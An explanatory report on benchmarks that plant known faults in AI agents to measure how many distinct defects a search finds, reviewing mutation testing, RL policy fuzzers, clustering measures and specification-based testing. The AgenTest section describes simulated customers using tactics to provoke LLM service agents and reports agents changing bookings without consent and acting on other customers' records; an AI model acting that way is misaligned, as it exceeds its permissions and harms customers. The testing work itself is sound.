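# Measuring how many distinct agent defects a search finds, using injected faults

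## What an injected-fault benchmark measures

An injected-fault benchmark evaluates a method for finding defects in AI agents by planting a known set of defects in an agent and counting how many the method finds. An agent here is any system that acts step by step in an environment, such as a trained policy or a language model with tools. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, from what the agent observes to its next action. The idea of injecting faults comes from software engineering, where people have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s to measure how well their tests catch them.

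The benchmark needs known defects because a count of failures doesn't show how many distinct defects caused them. Suppose an automated search runs a driving agent through 100,000 random traffic scenes and records 1,001 crashes. In 1,000 of them, the agent brakes too late on a wet road because of one flaw in how it estimates stopping distance. In the other, it turns across a cyclist's path because of an unrelated flaw in how it estimates the speed of small vehicles. Another search that recorded ten crashes, five from each flaw, would score about a hundred times lower on crash count but would have found the same two defects.

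### Failures and faults

Each of those crashes is a failure, meaning one observed run in which the agent does something wrong. The flaw behind it is a fault, and one fault can cause any number of failures. Reliability engineers have long distinguished the two. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as the event in which a system departs from correct service, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the bad internal state that leads to it. Anyone watching the car can see the crash, but someone has to infer the fault afterwards, and they can get it wrong.

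A fault can also sit dormant, in their terms, until something activates it. The braking fault is dormant on dry roads. The probability that a random test makes a fault cause a failure is its trigger rate, here about 1 in 100 for the braking fault and 1 in 100,000 for the cyclist fault. (The second figure rests on a single crash, so it is little better than a guess, but it will do for illustration.)

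Published work uses these words inconsistently. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses "fault" for every starting situation in which a policy fails, so its fault counts are what this report calls failure counts. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) reserves "bug" for the defect in the code. It warns that crash counts often overstate the number of bugs, and that automatic methods for merging duplicate crashes do not reliably identify the cause.

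### Tests and searches

A test of an agent has a starting configuration, a run and a verdict, whereas a test of an ordinary program can be as simple as an input and an expected output. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The starting configuration consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024, *μPRL*). The agent then repeatedly observes and acts until the episode ends. It fails if the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tips past 12 degrees. For a language-model agent, the starting configuration is a task and a set of tools, and the verdict may depend on whether the agent called a tool it had no permission to use.

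An oracle is the rule testers use to decide whether a run shows a defect, and a search can find only the defects its oracle can detect. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) inspected 100 planted bugs that automated searches of ordinary C and C++ programs had missed in 24-hour runs. They judged that 84 of the bugs changed the program's behaviour in ways a simple check for crashes was unlikely to detect.

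Random testing draws starting configurations at random from the allowed range, runs each one, and keeps the failures. The tests are independent, so a fault with trigger rate *p* turns up at least once in *n* tests with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the cyclist fault, this is about 63% over 100,000 drives. The method is slow to find rare faults, but finding a thousand braking crashes does not lower its chance of hitting the cyclist fault. Researchers use it as the baseline that a cleverer search should beat.

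Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep a pool of inputs, change one slightly, run the program on the result, and add the new input to the pool if it causes new behaviour, such as executing code that no earlier input had reached. MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues' fuzzer for trained policies, applies the same loop to starting situations. According to Mazouni and colleagues, it fits a statistical model to the sequences of states from earlier runs and keeps a starting situation when its sequence is improbable enough under that model. Any search that works by small changes risks finding the same defect repeatedly, because inputs close to a failing one tend to fail for the same reason.

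Quality-diversity search keeps the best example found for each of many different behaviours. MAP-Elites, a widely used version, divides a space of behaviours into a grid and stores one example per cell. Mazouni and colleagues tried it on a policy that lands a spacecraft, with a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A run's cell depended on where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. In each round the algorithm alters some of the stored starting situations, runs the policy from them, and stores a result if its cell is empty or if the policy earned a lower total reward than in the example already there. It compares rewards because pass or fail alone doesn't show how close a run came to failing. The grid discourages repetition, but different cells can still hold the same fault because they are defined by behaviour. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that some of their landers touched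 down in quite different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain.

### Mutation testing

Programmers faced a version of the counting problem long before there were policies to test. If a program passes all its tests, the program may be good or the tests may be weak. Richard Lipton sketched a way to tell which in a student paper in 1971. Hamlet (1977), in *Testing Programs with the Aid of a Compiler*, proposed storing input-output examples inside a program so that the compiler could check them, and argued that some finite sets of examples exercise a program's structure as well as any tests can. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect. If it holds, a programmer can grade a set of tests by making small errors in the program on purpose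 and counting how many the tests expose.

That practice is mutation testing, and its vocabulary has carried over to agents. A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to" in a comparison. Applying the operator at one place yields a mutant, a copy of the program with an injected fault. A test kills the mutant if the mutant and the original behave differently on it. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

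mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, works through a small program that converts line endings between operating systems. Seven test files kill one of four mutants, a score of 25%. One of the three survivors is equivalent to the original program, so no test could kill it, and the fairer score is one in three, or 33%. No algorithm can identify equivalent mutants in general, so somebody usually has to look. An eighth file, which mixes two kinds of line ending, kills another mutant and should have killed the last one too. It did not, because the original program had a native fault, one present before any were injected, that made it fail on that file in the same way as the mutant. One of the chapter's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

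Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out two assumptions behind mutation testing. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program by someone who understands the task is either correct or close to a correct program, so tests need only rule out the close alternatives. The coupling effect is the assumption that tests which rule out the very close alternatives, the mutants, also rule out the other close ones. Both assumptions are about people writing code. Nobody writes the weights of a trained policy by hand, so both need new evidence for policies.

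Operators for agents change things besides code. Thomas and colleagues alter how a policy trains, for example by cutting training short. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats a language-model agent as a combination of prompt, tools, model and context, and each of its operators changes exactly one of the four. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) has fourteen operators for groups of agents that delegate tasks to one another. It also has three separate criteria for a kill: a change in how the agents coordinate, a change in the task verdict or the sequence of steps, and a forbidden tool call.

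Some recent work on language-model agents uses "fault injection" to mean introducing errors through the agent's surroundings. In *SSCBench* (2026) and *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), for example, a tool call goes wrong or a reply from another agent arrives about 15 seconds late. The agent itself may have no defects. Such experiments can measure how well an agent recovers or how well a monitor locates the error, but they don't put a known defect in the agent for a search to find.

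### One fault per copy, or several in one agent

Benchmark builders can arrange their injected faults in two ways. They can make many copies of the agent, each with a single fault, run the search on every copy separately, and report the share of copies it detects. This is the usual form of mutation testing, which Thomas and colleagues apply to trained policies. Or they can put several faults into one agent and require the search to find each one.

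The several-faults design goes back to the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills proposed estimating how many native errors a program contains by inserting known errors and testing for both kinds together. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, later showed how to put correct confidence limits on the estimate. If testers find 8 of 10 planted errors along with 12 native ones, and native errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had about 15 native errors, of which about 3 remain. A benchmark for searches needs only the fraction of planted errors found, which here is 8 out of 10.

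*Magma* is a close modern counterpart for fuzzers of ordinary software. Hazimeh and colleagues took 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into seven programs, about 17 per program. Each bug came with a small check that records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it triggers the bug.

The choice of design matters most for a search that gets stuck. An extreme example is a search that tries random drives until the first crash, then spends the rest of its budget on small variations of that crash. Suppose the two driving faults from before have trigger rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the search has a budget of 500,000 drives per agent. Suppose also that the agent never crashes for any other reason, that one crash is enough to count a fault as found, and that variations on a braking crash never trigger the cyclist fault.

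With one fault per copy, this search finds the braking fault almost at once and the cyclist fault with probability 99.3%. Random testing does equally well, since the two methods are identical up to the first crash. Getting stuck on that crash doesn't lower the search's score, because the copy contains no other fault. When both faults are in one agent, the search settles on whichever crash comes first, which is a braking crash about 1,000 times out of 1,001, and finds only one of the two faults. Random testing still finds both with probability 99.3%. So a search can score very well on single-fault copies and still, on a real agent, find a thousand wet-road crashes and no other defect. Only the several-faults design tests for this directly.

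A benchmark that packs many faults into one program may still do little to penalize a fuzzer that keeps returning to one bug. Görz and colleagues combined 141,278 mutations into 37,146 programs to save computing time. They grouped mutations that were unlikely to interact, split a group when a crashing input had touched more than one of them, and restarted the fuzzer on the mutants that survived. They aimed to reach the verdict that each mutation would have produced alone, as in the one-fault-per-copy design.

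Single-fault copies are still useful, and better for some purposes. They show whether a search can reach and recognise a given kind of fault at all, with little doubt about the cause of a failure. They can also distinguish strong tests from weak ones. On the spacecraft-landing task, using policies trained with a common algorithm called PPO, Thomas and colleagues compared starting situations that the original agent handled comfortably with situations that a neural network picked out as likely to cause failure. The easy set had an average mutation score of 0.08 and the hard set 0.73. However, they trained a separate network for each mutant, which is very different from a search that has to divide its effort among unknown faults.

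Builders who run both designs can also learn why a search missed a fault. If the search finds the fault when it is alone in a copy but misses it when the agent has nine others, the other faults are interfering with the search. If the search misses it in both settings, the fault was probably too hard for that search to find.

"Getting in the way" can mean that the search is stuck or that one fault masks another. For example, a drive that ends in a wet-road crash at the first junction never reaches the cyclist at the second. In *Mutation Analysis*, Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) consider masking very unlikely in ordinary programs because of the coupling effect. There is less reason to assume masking is rare for an agent whose run stops at its first crash.

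### From injection to score

With either design, a benchmark has five parts, in this order:

1. Inject. The builders choose mutation operators, produce the faulty agent or agents, and keep a record of what they changed.
2. Check. They confirm that each fault has some effect, since an equivalent mutant would count against every search alike. They also discard faults that make the agent crash on nearly every drive, because any search would find those. And they test the unmodified agent, to learn which failures it already had.
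3. Search. Each search under comparison gets the same agents, the same oracle and the same budget, with repeated runs because chance plays a large part in the results.
4. Attribute. For every failure, the builders decide which fault caused it. With one fault per copy this is close to automatic, native faults aside. With several faults in one agent it takes real work, and any mistake goes straight into the score.
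5. Score. For single-fault copies, the score is the share of copies detected. For an agent with several faults it is the discovery rate, the share of the known faults that the search finds. On the driving agent, 1,000 wet-road crashes score one out of two, and a single crash with the cyclist brings the score to two out of two.

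## Counting distinct failures when the faults are unknown

Most people who test an agent have no list of its faults to check a search against. They have only the failures they observed, so they have to estimate the number of distinct problems by counting something observable. Researchers have counted different starting situations or trajectories (the sequences of states in runs), filled cells of a behaviour grid, clusters of similar inputs or trajectories, and, for language-model agents, violated rules. Some also measure how far apart the failing runs end.

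These measures can give very different counts for the same failures. The driving agent with two faults crashed 1,001 times. If every crash began from a different traffic scene, there are 1,001 distinct failing inputs. A grid of speed against distance to the next junction might have crashes in 60 of its cells. A clustering algorithm might return three groups, two of them containing wet-road crashes at different speeds. If the only written rule is that the car must not hit anything, the agent has violated one specification.

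### Different inputs and trajectories

The simplest approach is to count every failure that isn't an exact copy of another. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) calls a crash "unique" if its starting situation or its trajectory differs from those of the other crashes. The paper argues that a car which hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions may have misjudged the scene in one case and reacted too slowly in the other. But the car may also have made the same mistake both times, and the rule would still count two unique crashes.

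The rule seems to remove hardly any failures in practice. Kang and colleagues tested trained policies in three environments: MountainCar, where an underpowered car rocks its way out of a valley; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, a city-driving simulator. From 1,000 random starts in each, they estimated failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%. In the main experiment, 0.91%, 1.81% and 6.61% of the random tests produced unique crashes. These shares are close to the estimated failure rates, as they would be if nearly every failing run counted as unique.

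The main experiment compared six methods. Each had 12 hours per environment, and the researchers repeated everything with five random seeds. Besides random testing, the methods were:

- MDPFuzz, in an updated version, because Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, had found that simpler heuristics often beat its original guidance;
- QDFuzz, which is Kang and colleagues' name for the quality-diversity method that Mazouni's group proposed in 2024;
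- CureFuzz, which favours scenarios that a neural network predicts badly, as a sign that they are new;
- SeqDivFuzz, which cuts a run short if its states look too much like earlier ones;
- G-Model, which generates starting situations with a diffusion model.

Some starting situations are impossible for any policy, so a crash counted only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start.

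MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments, and much of its advantage came from speed. On BipedalWalker it ran 359,301 tests and found 11,945 unique crashes, while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,413 tests and found 97. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes there with every seed, the same as the number of starting situations it was given. It discards starting situations aggressively and ran out of situations to try within eight hours, so the figure probably depends more on how CureFuzz manages its pool than on the robot.

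A stricter filter can at least remove exact repeats of known failures. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ignores any failing start that matches, to four decimal places, one that already failed while the agent was training. On DonkeyCar, a simulated driving track, one search averaged 36.8 failures per run of 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were repeats of known failures. However, a start that differs from a known failure in the third decimal place passes the filter, even if both failures have the same cause.

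### Grid cells and final states

Mazouni and colleagues were the first to use quality-diversity search to look for varied failures in trained policies. They compared MAP-Elites and Novelty Search with MDPFuzz and random testing. Novelty Search ignores reward and searches only for behaviour unlike what it has already found. The environments were Lunar Lander (the spacecraft task), Bipedal Walker, and a version of Taxi in which a policy collects and delivers passengers on an 18 by 13 map. Each method ran 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds, and the results are medians.

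For all four methods, they sorted the runs into the same 50 by 50 grid and counted the cells that contained at least one failure. They also wanted a measure that didn't depend on the grid's axes, which people choose by hand. So they took the final state of each failing run and averaged its distance to the three nearest final states of other failing runs. A high average means that the failures ended in widely scattered states.

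On Lunar Lander, the two measures gave conflicting results. MAP-Elites filled 189% more failing cells than random testing, and Novelty Search filled 138% more. But the final states of the failures that quality-diversity search found were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing.

Both results can be true because a run's cell depends only on the first touchdown, and the failure can come later. A craft that comes down away from the pad must still glide to it and may hit the terrain on the way. Four craft can therefore touch down in four places and strike the same ridge, filling four cells but ending in nearly the same state. It is also possible for two craft to fill a single cell by touching down in the same way, then crash far apart on opposite sides of the pad. Mazouni and colleagues suspect the first pattern in their quality-diversity results. MDPFuzz may have found slightly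 more of the second, with similar landings and failure states about 10% more spread out than those of random testing.

Neither measure shows how many faults caused the four ridge crashes. The policy may be unable to clear that ridge, which would be one fault. Or it may approach too fast from the left and too low from the right, which would be two faults that need separate fixes.

The number of failures may also explain part of the disagreement. MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failing starts than random testing, or about three times as many. Extra failures tend to fill extra cells, and the 189% increase in cells roughly matches the increase in failures. Extra failures also sit closer together. If failures were scattered at random over a flat area, tripling their number would shrink the distance to the nearest neighbours by about 42%. A search could therefore find everything that random testing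 finds, plus more failures in between, and score worse on spread. On Taxi, by contrast, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failing starts than random testing, and its failure states were up to 50% more spread out.

Counting failing cells favours MAP-Elites, because it works by filling this same grid. A finer grid can also raise the count without any new fault in the agent. A grid that separates landings well may have no equivalent in another task. On Bipedal Walker, with axes for distance travelled and body angle, no method filled significantly more failing cells than random testing. Mazouni and colleagues tried three other pairs of axes there, and that result barely changed. The choice of axes did affect the search itself, with Novelty Search finding from about 20% fewer failing starts than random testing to 90% more, depending on the pair.

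### Clusters of inputs and trajectories

A clustering algorithm can set the boundaries between groups of failures. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, set out a procedure that later studies adapted. They pool the failures from all the searches under comparison and write each trajectory as a list of numbers, padding the shorter lists with zeros to equal length. Then they run *k*-means, which divides the trajectories into *k* groups around *k* centres. A search covers a cluster if at least one of its failures is in it. They repeat the procedure for the starting situations.

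Somebody has to choose *k*, and they use the silhouette score to do it. For each failure, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

and the average over all failures lies between −1 and 1. High values mean tight clusters that are far apart. Biagiola and Tonella start at *k* = 2 and accept a larger *k* only if it beats the best score so far by at least 20%.

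This procedure can never return a single cluster, because *b* is undefined when there is no other cluster. A thousand nearly identical crashes would still be split into two clusters. The 20% rule can also make the count too low when there are many kinds of failure. The score cannot exceed 1, so if two clusters score above 0.83, no larger number of clusters can score 20% higher. This could happen if ten kinds of crash looked fairly similar and an eleventh looked nothing like them.

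Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (*The Pursuit of Diversity*, 2025) go further and treat each trajectory cluster as a distinct type of failure. They extended INDAGO, Biagiola and Tonella's search, to reward variety in the starting situations as well as a high predicted chance of failure. On a car-parking task, INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 clusters over 50 runs, and the extended version found 10 failures in 7 clusters. Which search did better therefore depends on whether failures or clusters are counted.

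Kang and colleagues took their diversity measures from this work. Their averages for the two harder environments were as follows.

| Method | BipedalWalker: unique crashes | Input clusters | Trajectory clusters | CARLA: unique crashes | Input clusters | Trajectory clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
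| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 49% more crashes than random testing, but they fell into fewer trajectory clusters (13.0 against 15.8). On MountainCar, MDPFuzz, random testing and QDFuzz each found between 5,400 and 5,900 crashes, and the other three methods each found between 1,000 and 1,250. All six averaged 2.0 trajectory clusters, so that measure could not distinguish them. For the three environments combined, the researchers' significance tests put random testing, QDFuzz and G-Model in the top group for trajectory clusters and found no significant differences for input clusters.

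On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into an average of 2.0 trajectory clusters, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the crashes are very similar. They may be right, but 2.0 is the lowest value the silhouette method can produce. Of the 36 cluster averages in the study, 20 are exactly 2.0 and none is lower. An average of 2.0 could therefore mean one kind of crash, two, or many that the 20% rule did not separate.

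The number of distinct failures can depend on whether one clusters the inputs or the trajectories. SeqDivFuzz found 97 crashes on BipedalWalker. Their starting situations formed 8.0 clusters, but the robot's movements formed only 2.0. (The paper's discussion at one point gives the 8 as a trajectory figure, but its table lists it under inputs.) This clustering suggests that the robot fell in only a few ways despite the varied terrain.

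No value is below 2.0, which also suggests that Kang and colleagues clustered each method's crashes separately. When methods share a set of clusters, all of a search's crashes can fall into just one. This nearly happened with the DonkeyCar search that kept replaying old failures, which averaged 1.1 clusters. If the clusters were separate, MDPFuzz's 13.0 and random testing's 15.8 come from two different ways of dividing up crashes, and a reader couldn't tell from these numbers which kinds of crash both methods found.

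Even with shared clusters, which method covers the most clusters can depend on *k*. Xu and colleagues therefore report results for every *k* from 2 to 40 in their tests of DreamTest, which learns to simulate the agent's runs and uses the simulation to predict which starts will fail. On DonkeyCar, when the search chose starts purely by their predicted chance of failure, several rival predictors covered more clusters than DreamTest at small *k*, but DreamTest covered more at large *k*. They caution that such clusters "remain proxies for distinct faults and root causes".

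Kang and colleagues looked for a link between clusters and causes by examining four BipedalWalker crashes, two from each of two clusters. In one cluster's crashes the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other's it failed to recover its balance and fell backwards. They take these to be different root causes, but four crashes is a very small sample, and one fault could produce both kinds of fall, for instance if the policy misestimates the height of the ground. A proper test of the link needs failures whose causes are already known.

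Their other evidence is also hard to interpret. The six methods had almost no failing starts in common, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that each method exposes different behaviour. But there are so many possible starts that two searches could each trigger the same fault thousands of times without sharing a failing start. A classifier trained on one method's BipedalWalker failures to predict crashes was right 93% to 100% of the time on another method's runs, where always answering "no crash" would have scored about 70%. This might point to shared causes, or it might only mean that a robot in the last 25 steps before a fall looks much the same whatever made it fall.

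Kang and colleagues also tested how useful the crashes were for repair. They retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes, using the same amount of crash data each time, and then ran all six methods again. After retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found by far the fewest, every method found between 2% and 79.5% fewer crashes. After retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes, five of the six methods found fewer. So finding a hundred times as many crashes did not clearly produce better training data. However, retraining changes the whole network, so the results don't show how many faults either set of crashes contained.

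### Violated specifications

A language-model agent usually has written instructions, and testers can count how many it breaks. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three customer-service agents that handle airline, retail and telecom requests. It used a language model to extract rules from the agents' prompts and tool descriptions and to add rules that any such business would expect, for example that a customer may change only their own booking. It then split the rules into 551 specifications, each stating when it applies, what request triggers it, and what the agent must or must not do. The airline's cancellation rule, for instance, became four cases in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must not. Human annotators judged 88% of the specifications correct.

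A simulated customer then tested 504 of the specifications, once with a plain request and twice with a tactic meant to provoke a mistake, such as giving consent before the agent has listed the details. The researchers checked the violations by hand and counted one bug per violated specification, however many conversations violated it.

AgenTest found 89 bugs when the agents ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when they ran on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three existing approaches together found 26 and 49, respectively. One of them, IntellAgent, generates conversations from combinations of the agent's policies, and its results show how far a raw count of failures can exceed the number of distinct bugs. Its most frequent bug appeared in 41 conversations on DeepSeek and 93 on Qwen. On average, each bug IntellAgent found appeared in 5.8 conversations on DeepSeek and 8.4 on Qwen, while each bug AgenTest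 found appeared in 1.3 runs on both models.

Specifications also stay the same across searches, unlike clusters formed separately for each search's failures. Quan and colleagues could therefore count the AgenTest bugs that no other approach had found, which came to 83 on DeepSeek and 97 on Qwen. The count also includes failures that comparing final states would miss, since the final state alone did not reveal the violation in about 60% of the violating runs. For example, an agent that changes a booking before the customer agrees can leave the database exactly as a correct run would.

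But the total depends on how finely someone divides the rules. One rule accounted for 70 of IntellAgent's 93 violating conversations on DeepSeek and 169 of 280 on Qwen. It forbids the agent to state information that neither the customer nor a tool has provided. Both figures are well above those for IntellAgent's most frequent bug, presumably because the rule had been split into several specifications, so that breaking it in different situations counted as different bugs. Quan and colleagues also left out the rule that forbids the agent to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. The agents broke it in 69.3% of the plain-request tests on DeepSeek and 32.2% on Qwen, so every approach would have found violations of it.

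One fault can break several specifications. In nine of the bugs on DeepSeek and ten on Qwen, an agent acted on another customer's records, which the tools allow. A single ownership check shared by the tools might remove several of these bugs.

Several faults can also break the same specification. An agent might change a booking without consent because it took "maybe" for a yes, or because it lost track of the rule in a long conversation, and both would count as one bug. The other approaches found 20 bugs on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest missed, although it had tested every one of the specifications involved. Most of these failures arose in conversations where the customer wanted several things. If AgenTest had already found other violations of those specifications, the new failures would not have added to the combined total.

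### What the counts can rank

These counts can rank searches by the variety of failures they find if the searches have the same budget and oracle and are compared using the same grid, clusters or specifications. The ranking holds only for the kind of variety measured. On CARLA, MDPFuzz ranked first of six by unique crashes and last by trajectory clusters. This supports the claim that it found the most crashing starts, but not that it found the most defects.

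None of the counts gives the number of faults, or even a limit on it. A count is too high when one fault causes failures in many cells, and too low when two faults cause failures in the same cell. For example, a driving agent might crash at the same speed and the same distance from a junction either because it brakes too late or because it misjudges a cyclist. Thirteen clusters could come from one fault or from forty, and a search that covers twice as many clusters as another has not necessarily found twice as many faults.

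The counts also can't show how much a search has missed. Nobody knows how many cells of the Lunar Lander grid contain a possible failure, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a search has found. AgenTest tested 504 specifications, but nobody knows how many of those the agents would break in at least one conversation. Searches that cover more clusters or find more broken specifications may usually find more faults, but to check this, researchers need agents whose faults they already know.

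## Injecting faults by changing how an agent is trained

Testers can inject a fault into an ordinary program by editing its code, but a trained policy has only weights, so most people who want a faulty policy change how it is trained. They retrain the agent with corrupted rewards, without a step of the learning algorithm, or for less time. They know what they changed in the training, but they don't know in advance how the agent's behaviour will change, or whether it will change at all. Much of the work on these altered agents, called mutants, has gone into determining whether their behaviour changed.

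### Mutants of image classifiers

The method began with networks that classify images. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed sixteen mutation operators. Eight change the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some images, deleting others or removing a layer of the network. The other eight alter the trained network directly, without retraining. MuNN, another tool from 2018, worked only on trained networks. Its five operators included deleting neurons and changing weights, according to *MuFF* (2025), the paper on a later tool of the same kind.

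A mutant usually counts as killed if any test output differs from the original program's. This definition isn't useful for a network tested on 10,000 images, because almost any change to the network flips at least one answer, so nearly every mutant is killed and every test set looks excellent. Ma and colleagues therefore counted the classes killed in each mutant. If a mutant misclassifies some fours and some nines that the original network classified correctly, the test images have killed two of that mutant's ten digit classes. The mutation score is the average share of classes killed across all mutants. Ma and colleagues also discarded mutants with very high error rates. They did not intend their mutation operators to imitate developers' mistakes.

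Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, argued that a high mutation score is better evidence of a good test set if the mutants come from real faults. They went through three published collections of faults in deep-learning systems, which drew on developers' forums, code repositories and interviews. They left out faults that crash the program, because any test would catch those, and derived 35 operators from the rest, of which they implemented 24. (Whether the resulting mutants behave like real faults is a separate question, which *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) takes up.)

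DeepCrime also uses a statistical definition of a kill, which Jahangirova and Tonella had proposed earlier. Training is partly random, for instance in the initial weights, so two healthy networks trained on the same data will classify some images differently. Under the ordinary rule, a test could therefore "kill" a mutant that has no fault. Humbatova and colleagues instead train the original and the mutant 20 times each and measure every network's accuracy on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the two groups differ by at least half a standard deviation and the difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). With 20 networks in each group, significance is the stricter condition, because it usually requires a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

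Retrained networks are never identical, so under this definition a mutant can only be judged likely to be equivalent, when no difference stands out from the noise. Humbatova and colleagues use the training data to make this judgment, reasoning that a network is most sensitive to the inputs it learned from. They count a mutation operator as killable only if the training data kills at least one version of the mutation. They also measure the test set's mutation score relative to the training data. In their example, the training data kills every mutant that lost more than 5% of its training examples, while the test set kills only those that lost more than 25%. The possible range runs up to 99%, so the training data covers 94 percentage points of it and the test set covers 74, which gives the test set a score of 0.74 ÷ 0.94, or 0.79.

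Mutants can also be too easy to kill. Humbatova and colleagues estimate each input's killing probability as the share of the 20 pairs of networks in which the original gets the input right and the mutant gets it wrong. They call a mutant trivial if this probability averages at least 0.90 over the training data. This threshold removes very few mutants. On a task with ten equally common classes and a nearly perfect original, even a mutant that guessed at random would average only about 0.9.

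This retraining is slow. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites a case in which generating and analysing DeepCrime's mutants took more than 123 hours for one small network for recognising handwritten digits.

### Mutants of reinforcement-learning agents

*Towards Mutation Testing of Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Sun and Sun, 2022) extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. Its operators include disturbing the rewards, repeating states and removing neurons, and it counted a mutant as killed if its average reward fell below 80% of a healthy agent's. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) objected that some of these operators apply only to certain learning algorithms, that others would mostly make the program crash, and that others match no reported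 fault. It introduced RLMutation, a tool with eleven operators on three levels.

| Level | Operator | What goes wrong during training |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Reward noise | The agent receives rewards with random noise added |
| Environment | Mangled | The agent receives a next state and a reward that have nothing to do with each other or with its action |
| Environment | Random | The next state and reward belong together but come from an unrelated moment |
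| Environment | Repeat | The agent receives its previous observation again |
| Agent | No discount factor | Distant rewards count as much as immediate ones |
| Agent | No reverse | The program adds up an episode's rewards in the wrong order |
| Agent | Missing state update | The agent's record of its current state never changes |
| Agent | Missing terminal state | The program fails to save the state in which an episode ended |
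| Agent | Incorrect loss function | The network learns from a wrong measure of its own error |
| Policy | Activation change | The network uses a different function inside its neurons |
| Policy | Optimiser change | A different procedure adjusts the network's weights |

The environment-level operators imitate faulty sensors or a badly built simulator, and the agent-level operators imitate coding mistakes. Tambon and colleagues tried them on CartPole and Lunar Lander with three common learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. They trained 20 agents for each of 68 combinations of mutant, algorithm and task, plus 20 healthy agents for each algorithm and task, for a total of 1,480 agents.

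They then compared three definitions of a kill. The ratio rule, adapted from Lu's, pairs each mutated agent with a healthy one and kills the mutant if, in at least 80% of the pairs, the mutated agent earned less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward. The reward test is DeepCrime's statistical test with reward in place of accuracy. The distance test draws random groups of ten agents and uses the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how far the rewards of a mutated group lie from those of a healthy group, and how far the rewards of two healthy groups lie from each other. It kills the mutant if the first kind of distance differs enough from the second.

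Of the 68 combinations, the ratio rule killed 44, the reward test 49 and the distance test 57. The ratio rule is the most affected by luck in training. Healthy DQN agents on Lunar Lander averaged 155 points with a standard deviation of 84, so an unlucky healthy agent can easily score less than a lucky mutated one. When A2C learned CartPole from noisy rewards, the ratio fell below the threshold in only 25% of pairs, but both statistical tests killed the mutant.

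A rule can kill more mutants by raising more false alarms, so the extra kills may not be the improvement that Tambon and colleagues take them for. The distance test may have this problem because it repeatedly draws its groups from the same 40 agents. The distances are therefore not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will find significance too easily. Running each rule on a second batch of 20 healthy agents, as if they were mutants, would show how often the rule kills an agent with no fault, but the paper reports no such check.

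The code that injects a fault can also have bugs, which can make a benchmark's list of known faults wrong. In 2023, the RLMutation researchers corrected an error in the code that was supposed to remove the discount factor from DQN. On CartPole, the correction lowered the share of pairs below the ratio threshold from 100% to 55%, so the ratio rule no longer killed the mutant, although the two statistical tests still did.

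For test cases, Tambon and colleagues varied the masses of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the gravity and side-engine power in Lunar Lander. They searched for settings just different enough to affect healthy agents. Six of the mutants, including those with a wrong loss function or no state updates, were killed in practically every environment, and the researchers regard these as too easy to kill to be of much interest. A few others were killed in only some environments. For example, a Lunar Lander agent trained by PPO with a changed activation function was killed in four of eight environments under the reward test, mostly those with weaker gravity.

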